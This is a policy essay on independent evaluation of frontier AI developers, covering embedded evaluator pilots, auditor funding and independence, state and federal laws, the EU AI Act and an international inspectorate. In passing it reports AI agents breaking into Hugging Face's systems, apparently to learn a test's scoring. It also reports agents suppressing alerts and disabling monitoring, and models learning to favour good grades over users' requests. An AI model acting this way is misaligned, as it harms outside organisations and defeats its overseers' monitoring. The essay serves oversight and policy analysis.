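If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could check the system's logs for the gap and publish it if it found one. If there were no logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge, and careful evaluators would want a second source anyway. But the engineer may not want the company to know that somebody has talked, and a request for confirmation could make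 it easy to guess who did.

Together, the two rules would discourage the people evaluators most need to hear from. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four organisations can read the messages on OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

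### Redactions, appeals and departures

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Under these terms, OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Evaluators can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

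OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can say if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights, and under its agreement OpenAI also cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain OpenAI's restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 sample clauses, which made the contract itself confidential.

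One old restriction still prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. If its evaluators found that an internal model often deceived its users while the released ones rarely did, the public would read only about the released ones. However, the full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the management team would know about the internal model.

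The same committee handles appeals. If Transluce disagrees with a decision on access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee can compare the full report with the published one. It is part of OpenAI's governing body, though Transluce describes it as independent. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, report to a board on which the inspected state has at most one vote in 35.

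OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone moves between an assessor and the company it assesses, like the one-year wait that Sarbanes-Oxley imposes on some auditors. It reduces the temptation to please a possible future employer. It also requires evaluators to give up a lot, because a few companies employ many of the qualified people in the field.

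### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

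OpenAI's Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

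The best evidence comes from Transluce, which has reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. It says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This suggests that OpenAI had not fulfilled Altman's promise when the pilots began, though it may still do so.

The table compares the three arrangements that come closest to third-party assessment and whose terms are clearest.

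| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each team member |
| Who pays? | METR takes no payment, but accepts access and free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing for the tests | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
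| Who produces the evidence? | METR, using most internal systems | Apollo, using selected models and records, and interviews with approved staff | Transluce, using selected models, tests and records |
| Who controls publication? | METR, apart from redactions in agreed categories | Apollo, apart from redactions and statements by staff that it cannot confirm | Transluce, apart from redactions and all results on internal-only models |
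| Who can end the work? | Anthropic, whose commitment is voluntary | The pilot ends after four months | The pilot ends after six weeks |

All three arrangements are weakest on who appoints the evaluator and who can end the work. A developer that dislikes a report can let the pilot finish and invite a different evaluator next time, without dismissing anyone. An evaluator can also withdraw. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A public refusal like this at least prevents a company from presenting an inadequate test as a favourable result.

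### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 had already shown how much outside evaluators' work depends on the time they are given. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit to investigate. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site and later returned twice, for a total of six days.

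The investigators had far more material than they could read. According to METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three people reading for eight hours on each of the six days would have had about seven seconds per item.

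The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, and warned in their report that these had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He also said that researchers still lacked good ways to understand what many agents working together are doing.

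Investigators can measure this kind of error, though it takes time. If they picked 100 of the agents' summaries at random, compared them with the original messages and found mistakes in ten, they could estimate that between 5% and 18% of all the summaries were wrong. Readers would then know how far to trust a general statement about what the agents did. The estimate would help much less if the whole case depended on one message that an agent had overlooked.

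METR called the investigation brief in its title, and Mother Jones fairly described the result as "not exactly a complete study". The investigators still reached a useful conclusion, which was that they thought the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI could not have made this conclusion credible alone, because a public explanation is more convincing from people who do not work for the company whose agents caused the damage, even if that company decided how long they could stay.

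Longer visits with a narrower purpose have produced more definite results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR published accounts of these visits in March and October 2026. Such work requires less judgement than reconstructing what 1,200 agents were trying to do, because an evaluator who finds a weakness can demonstrate it.

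### More access, more redactions

METR's most detailed look inside a developer became public on 5 November 2026. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic had given METR internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also interviewed employees. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The work is still the best available indication of what embedded evaluators may be able to publish.

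METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the speedup. The estimate was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower development. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed about some of these judgments, and the redactions prevented them from giving more detailed estimates.

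METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own safety limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An assessor under Anthropic's control would probably not have published this disagreement.

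Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A year earlier, Anthropic had redacted only a little of its own report. Deeper access seems to have given METR better evidence, but Anthropic would not let METR share much of it with anyone else.

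McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies speed up too, increasing the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but they apply to the same information, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have published it if only safety had been at stake.

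Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from AI, had argued in September that evaluators should not have to ask for this much trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, so she thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can keep a client's records private because other accountants know what the accountant was supposed to check. When the methods are in doubt, other researchers need to see the evidence to tell whether the assessor used it well.

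Her argument is strong, but the danger of giving competitors a recipe remains. A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of secrecy, could read the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the first one's conclusions. The IAEA does something similar when it sends duplicate samples to more than one laboratory. A second review would reveal careless reasoning, but not evidence that the company had withheld from both evaluators.

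Developers also have reason to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and spent a substantial amount of its credit for public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Working on a developer's own computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, keeps the developer's secrets off the evaluator's systems.

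As a further precaution, Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work hidden from other METR employees, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but the team also cannot show its evidence to colleagues who know the subject and have no ties to the people at Anthropic.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they help support its general work.

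With that much money from donors, METR could presumably buy the tokens, but donors cannot provide an unreleased model or a desk at Anthropic. Without that access, METR's reports would lose much of their value. The same is true of Transluce, which is taking no payment for its pilot. An evaluator that refuses fees does not depend on a company's money, but it still needs the company to let it in.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the opposite problem. Accenture, a large consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, is also a business partner of Anthropic. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

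Accenture has a good reason to find faults, since a dangerous model could harm its clients, but it also benefits if those clients trust the models it recommends. As a business partner, Accenture is not a third party in the sense used here, however careful its testers are. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, so it would help readers to know how the company applies that standard to a partner.

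Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying evaluators. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors and argued that the field needs stable funding. This is a fair point, because donors can lose interest and few could support a large profession. Donors may also have interests of their own. If a donor owned shares in a developer, evaluators would again be paid by someone with a stake in their findings.

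Owning shares in the company is a particular problem for individual experts. A former employee with a large holding could lose a lot of money if her report delayed a new model. Some researchers think that working outside the company and holding no shares in it removes a substantial part of the conflict of interest. Others reply that most of the conflict remains when a large company grants access to a small organisation, because the organisation will want that access again.

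Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Experts often cannot freely sell shares in a private company, but they can sell shares in a listed one, so an evaluator could more reasonably require them to do so. But once the company is listed, embedded evaluators may learn about a serious fault before investors do, and they would need strict rules against trading on it.

### Limits on income from one client

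Auditors elsewhere often face a 10% limit on the share of their fees that can come from one client. A firm whose clients all paid equally would need at least ten clients to meet that limit, or seven to meet a 15% limit. If six frontier developers all paid the same evaluator equally, each would supply 16.7% of its fees, so a specialist firm could not meet either limit without other customers or donations.

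A large consulting firm could easily meet such a limit on fees, because even a contract worth many millions would be a small part of its income. But the limit would not count the money the firm makes by helping clients use the developer's models. On its own, the rule could exclude a small specialist with no other ties to the developer and admit one of the developer's business partners. A sensible rule would count every commercial tie, including joint ventures, resale agreements and free computing.

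Disclosure would let readers judge such ties. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions for evaluators. If all the outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic reported under the same headings, readers could compare their access and restrictions without piecing them together from announcements, posts and press reports. Readers would still have to decide how much a particular restriction mattered. Disclosure also cannot help an evaluator who wants to publish a finding but fears not being invited back.

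### Paying through a levy or a pool

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could then not reward a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one, as with Gujarat's central pool and the American nuclear regulator's fees.

The cost would be modest. At an assumed $5 million per developer, which fits Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for AAL-3, assessing six developers would cost $30 million a year. If the six had a combined revenue of $100 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.03% would cover it. Anthropic's share of the planned investment with Accenture is $200 million a year, enough for 40 such assessments, although that money is meant for building capacity and not only for auditing Anthropic.

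If the developers ran the fund together, they could still favour evaluators who caused little trouble, and a strict evaluator could lose all its clients at once. The fund's managers would therefore need to be independent of the developers and assign evaluators themselves. Developers would also have to accept the evaluators they were assigned, and a company that currently approves individual team members may not agree to that voluntarily.

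A fund would also need a way to check the quality of evaluators' work. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, as in Gujarat, or plant known faults in a model or monitoring system and count how many the evaluator found. That would work for checking skills such as breaking through a safeguard, but it would not show much about whether the evaluator had judged the overall risk correctly.

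### Friendship and inside knowledge

Even an evaluator with secure funding would spend months among the people it assesses. Anthropic's staff are supposed to treat METR's team much as they treat colleagues, and people find it hard to write that a colleague they like has been careless. The audits of suppliers' factories suggest that familiarity has a real but limited effect, since teams with a returning auditor recorded 4% fewer violations. The effect could be larger for an embedded evaluator, who has far more contact with a company than an occasional factory auditor does.

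Evaluators may also come to share a company's assumptions. Apollo's pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent models from scheming against their developers. Apollo will now investigate whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. It knows more about this than almost anyone, but it may be slow to doubt methods it has studied with OpenAI. But the joint work also found that models can increasingly favour whatever earns a good grade over what users ask for, so working together did not prevent an unwelcome result.

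Supporters of embedding reply that evaluators who stay outside miss too much. In the earlier example of two imaginary auditors, the outsider found 40% of serious faults and reported 95% of those, for a score of 0.38. If embedding raised his detection rate to 80%, his score would fall below 0.38 only if familiarity made him so reluctant that he reported less than 47.5% of the faults he found, half his original rate.

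But nobody has measured how much embedding improves detection at an AI developer. The improvement could be much less than a doubling, particularly if the company chooses which staff and models the evaluators see. Evaluators on a six-week pilot with limited access might form friendships without learning much more than an outsider would. Restrictions on access weaken the main argument for putting evaluators inside the company.

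Developers could keep most of the benefit by rotating evaluators between companies. An evaluator might spend a year at Anthropic and then a year at OpenAI, bringing her experience of what careless testing looks like. Outsiders could review her conclusions before publication. However, developers would probably resist this kind of rotation more than any other, because she would arrive at each new company knowing a competitor's secrets. Anthropic already gives that reason for withholding its model architecture from METR.

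## Who can require an assessment, and what follows a bad result

Developers can refuse to rotate evaluators because they let evaluators in voluntarily. A government could take that choice away, but it would need several separate powers to make an assessment count:

- the power to demand an assessment from a developer that does not want one;
- the power to choose the assessor, or to license the assessors a developer may hire;
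- the power to see the full report, including whatever the published version leaves out;
- the power to stop or fine the developer after a bad result.

Governments often hold some of these powers without the others. A regulator that can fine a company but cannot demand a test has to wait until an accident happens or the company admits a problem. If it can demand a test but lets the company pick the tester, it may get false reports, as Gujarat did when factories chose their own pollution auditors. The IAEA can demand inspections, propose the inspectors and read their findings, but its board and the UN Security Council decide on penalties.

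Private parties can ask for assessments too. Brundage and colleagues expect rigorous audits to lead to more confident investment and deployment. An insurer or a large customer might therefore insist on an audit before signing a contract, though a customer who wants the model badly enough will sign without one.

### A voluntary accord and the first state laws

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It has had some effect, since OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro), although OpenAI also decided which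 assessments would count.

State laws are binding, though the earliest mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Ziosi, Scott Singer and others explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

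SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. A developer has to disclose how much it used third-party evaluators, but it can answer that it used none. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but nobody can use the law to halt a model. If delaying a release by a month would cost a developer $100 million (an invented figure), the maximum fine would be 1% of that. The fine is better at deterring false statements, because a company caught lying about safety also loses its customers' trust.

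New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar plan. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly requirement stops a developer from skipping the audit when it expects a bad result, though the audit's value will still depend on who picks the auditor and who reads the full report.

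California has started to address the choice of auditor. In 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he also ordered state agencies to implement both faster. But a register achieves little unless developers are required to hire an auditor from it.

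A panel of four experts appointed by Newsom recommended such a duty on 18 November. It proposed that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. The month before the panel made its recommendations, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they will be invited back.

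The panel would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Together, these changes would give California most of the powers it now lacks. But they need new legislation, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Two days before the panel reported, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He did not need a special AI law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second alleges that unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large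 number of people.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were losses of control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and the state relied on the company to count them. Much of the public evidence also came from OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited the company's own report that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

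The more incidents a developer finds and reports, the more a prosecutor can put in a complaint, while a company that never looked would have less to disclose. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and it points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. That objection has some merit, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier promises were false. An outside assessor with a right to inspect would reduce the advantage of not looking, because a developer could no longer keep problems off its record by ignoring them.

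The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from any misconduct, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

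A lawsuit also lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But the state filed this one four months after an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. Enforcement after the event can compensate victims and make the next company more careful, though it is a poor defence against an irreversible accident.

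### What the European Commission can do

The European Union has the fullest set of powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

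After a bad result, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which is much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

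The Commission does not evaluate every model, so most assessment happens under the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions. They can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched and could not find a qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, but the developer must send its own report on the model's risks to the Commission's AI Office.

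| Arrangement | Who can demand an assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who sees the full report | Who can stop or fine the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nobody | The developer | Whoever the developer allows | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | The developer | The developer; the state gets summaries of some risk assessments | The attorney general can seek fines |
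| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission for its own evaluations, the developer for others | The Commission, for evaluations it orders | The Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | The institute does its own tests | The institute, for its own tests | Nobody |

The Commission can withdraw a model only from the EU market, so a developer could keep a model out of Europe and still use it in its own offices in California. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not been released to anyone. The EU can fine such a company for breaking the rules on products it sells to Europeans, but it has much less power over what the company does before it sells anything.

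### Washington's unwritten veto

The US government has less formal power over frontier models than the Commission, but it has stopped them more abruptly. A June 2026 executive order asked developers to give federal agencies about a month's access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The administration finished a voluntary framework for the testing in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

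In the same month as the order, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, states in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers and who has seen the framework.

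The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the rule for passing. Secrecy is useful because a developer cannot train its model to pass a test it has not seen, and officials may have intelligence about an attacker that they cannot share. But without the rule, a company whose model fails can't tell what to fix, and the public can't tell a safety decision from a political one. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February. The ban does not show that the June suspension was a punishment, but the government published nothing that would rule that out.

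### Testers who depend on governments

The British and American governments' testing institutes do not sell their services to developers, so they don't risk losing clients, but they depend on others in different ways.

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access, of independent verification and of any power to halt a model.

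The institute's access to models also depends on a foreign government. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, outside British jurisdiction, and the United States blocked early British access to American models until October 2026. A British statute could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government forbade access again, an American developer would have to choose which government to obey, and most of its staff and data centres are in America.

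The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can reach American developers, but it sits in the Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business. The president it answers to sees AI as vital to global competition and as a driver of the stock market, according to the Associated Press. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. Britain has one too, since the committee that wants tougher rules also expects AI to add up to £38 billion a year to the economy and hopes to export AI testing as a service.

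Ministers can also change what an institute looks for. In 2025, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and the new names do not mean that the testers became less honest. But even an honest tester can miss important faults if its government has told it to look elsewhere. Fixed terms for directors, budgets set several years ahead and a legal duty to publish a summary of each test would help, because ministers would then have to overrule the testers in public.

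### The bills before Congress

The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced in the House in June 2026. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

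At the start of December, Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and to leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

Anthropic has been offering lawmakers its own draft. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but no other part of the government could suspend it. This would end orders like the one Anthropic received in June, so the company has an obvious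 interest in it, although a hearing before a judge would also protect its competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would station federal examiners inside the companies, an approach borrowed from American nuclear regulation rather than the IAEA. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and attach safeguards to each level. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check those safeguards during development. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks in military AI could face penalties. The proposal is still an outline and does not settle who could order a company to stop.

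| Proposal | Who would assess | Who could stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | A federal judge, for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Resident federal examiners | Not settled |
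| ARI's blueprint | Federal examiners, later with private firms | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court, for present or imminent severe harm |
| California panel | Licensed auditors | State officials, if the company refuses to contain a dangerous system |

Any federal law will be hard to pass before 2029. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Trump could then veto it. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for it, an override would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 31 more votes in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection,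 to have a better chance.

### How bad a result has to be

Most of these proposals let the government stop a model only when it can show that serious harm is imminent. This protects companies from officials who act out of nervousness or hostility. But assessors will seldom have evidence of imminent harm before something goes wrong, because it is easier to test whether a model has a dangerous capability than to predict when someone will use it.

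Suppose an auditor finds that a model's monitoring system failed for a month and that nobody can reconstruct what the model did in that time. This finding does not prove that harm is coming, so the Commerce Secretary might have no grounds to act under the FRONTIER Act's test. The IAEA's board could act in a similar case, because it needs only a failure to verify.

However, a regulator that copied the nuclear rule directly and stopped every model it could not clear would stop every frontier model, because no assessor can verify that a model lacks every dangerous capability. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can normally account for a can of plutonium, so a failure to do so is a reason for concern.

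ARI suggests a compromise between the two. Each developer would have to set out in advance the conditions under which it will halt, in a framework that meets federal standards. If the two sides later dispute whether a precaution is adequate, the developer would stop until they settle it. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, but only for conditions it already knew about. In the example, the framework might include a rule that the model must not run without working monitoring, and the auditor would need to prove only that the monitoring had failed. The approach depends on the regulator setting a good minimum standard, because developers would otherwise choose conditions they could never break.

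### Licensed auditors or state inspectors

The first argument for private auditors is that METR, Apollo and Transluce already employ researchers who can test frontier models. A licensing scheme could put them to work before a government had hired its own examiners. Private firms can also pay more than most public agencies. They are harder for politicians to control, because a president who wants a model released cannot order a private auditor to approve it. Having the state assign auditors, as in Gujarat, would reduce the risk that developers capture them.

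Private firms can also add capacity faster. ARI's blueprint covers five areas of risk, from biological weapons to loss of control. In its later phases, each developer would face two examinations in every area, so six developers would need 60 in each cycle. ARI prefers state inspectors, but it accepts that the government could maintain the necessary expertise and still probably be unable to carry out that many examinations.

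State inspectors have other strengths. They can work with classified information about weapons and foreign attackers, the law can give them a right to enter, and a developer cannot decline to renew their contract. ARI also argues that a private firm should never decide whether a company's precautions are good enough, because that is a decision about how much risk the public should bear. The British committee takes the same view of such decisions. This seems right, because a private auditor can establish that a safeguard fails once in 200 attempts but has no special authority to say whether that is acceptable.

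An inspectorate takes a long time to set up but may work quickly afterwards. In a scenario ARI describes, an imaginary developer, Unicorn, gives the government 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Examiners based at the company have known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory, which tests for the same kind of risk at every developer, then arrives to test the model. An outside auditor hired just for this assessment would spend part of the 45 days learning how the company works.

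The separate team is also a sensible precaution against capture, since its members do not share an office with the people whose work they judge. Resident examiners may still give developers too long to fix problems. ARI models them on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at large banks, an approach that has failed before. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly, although they had the legal power to do so.

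Few people know the subject well, whoever employs them. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI, and the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, respectively. Nothing suggests that any of these moves was improper. But a licensing board, an audit firm and a developer would all recruit from the same small group of experts, so waiting periods and disclosure rules would have to apply to public inspectors as well as private auditors.

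ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, because it thinks no healthy market of private auditors exists yet. Later, the developer would choose one accredited auditor for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Comparing their findings would show whether auditors are more lenient when developers choose them. If the auditors chosen by developers reported 4 serious faults in 30 examinations and the assigned ones reported 11 in the same 30 (invented numbers), the regulator would know to look more closely at the auditors chosen by developers.

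The government would keep doing some of the examinations itself in every phase. This would cost money and duplicate some of the private auditors' work. But without staff who could repeat the auditors' tests, the government would have to rely on developers, or wait for an accident, to learn which auditors' licences to revoke.

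## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

Even if a government examined its AI companies well, other governments would have to take its word for the results. A government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI also has a reason to go easy on them. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" therefore want inspectors who do not answer to any single government.

### What the inspectors would look at

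Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a detailed plan for an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, check compliance with them, and help countries share the benefits of the technology. It would deal only with the largest training runs, which he expects to come from five to ten companies. He thinks the agency could grow in five stages:

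1. Government institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes share their data and methods and run tests together.
3. Governments turn the best methods into common standards at international AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins. Staff compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and try out remote checks that show whether a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing.
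5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

Inspection comes last because it is the hardest to agree on. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The early stages would be useful even without the later ones, but do not automatically lead to them. The first stage has largely happened. The second ran into trouble even between close allies, when the United States stopped its developers from giving Britain's institute early access to their models.

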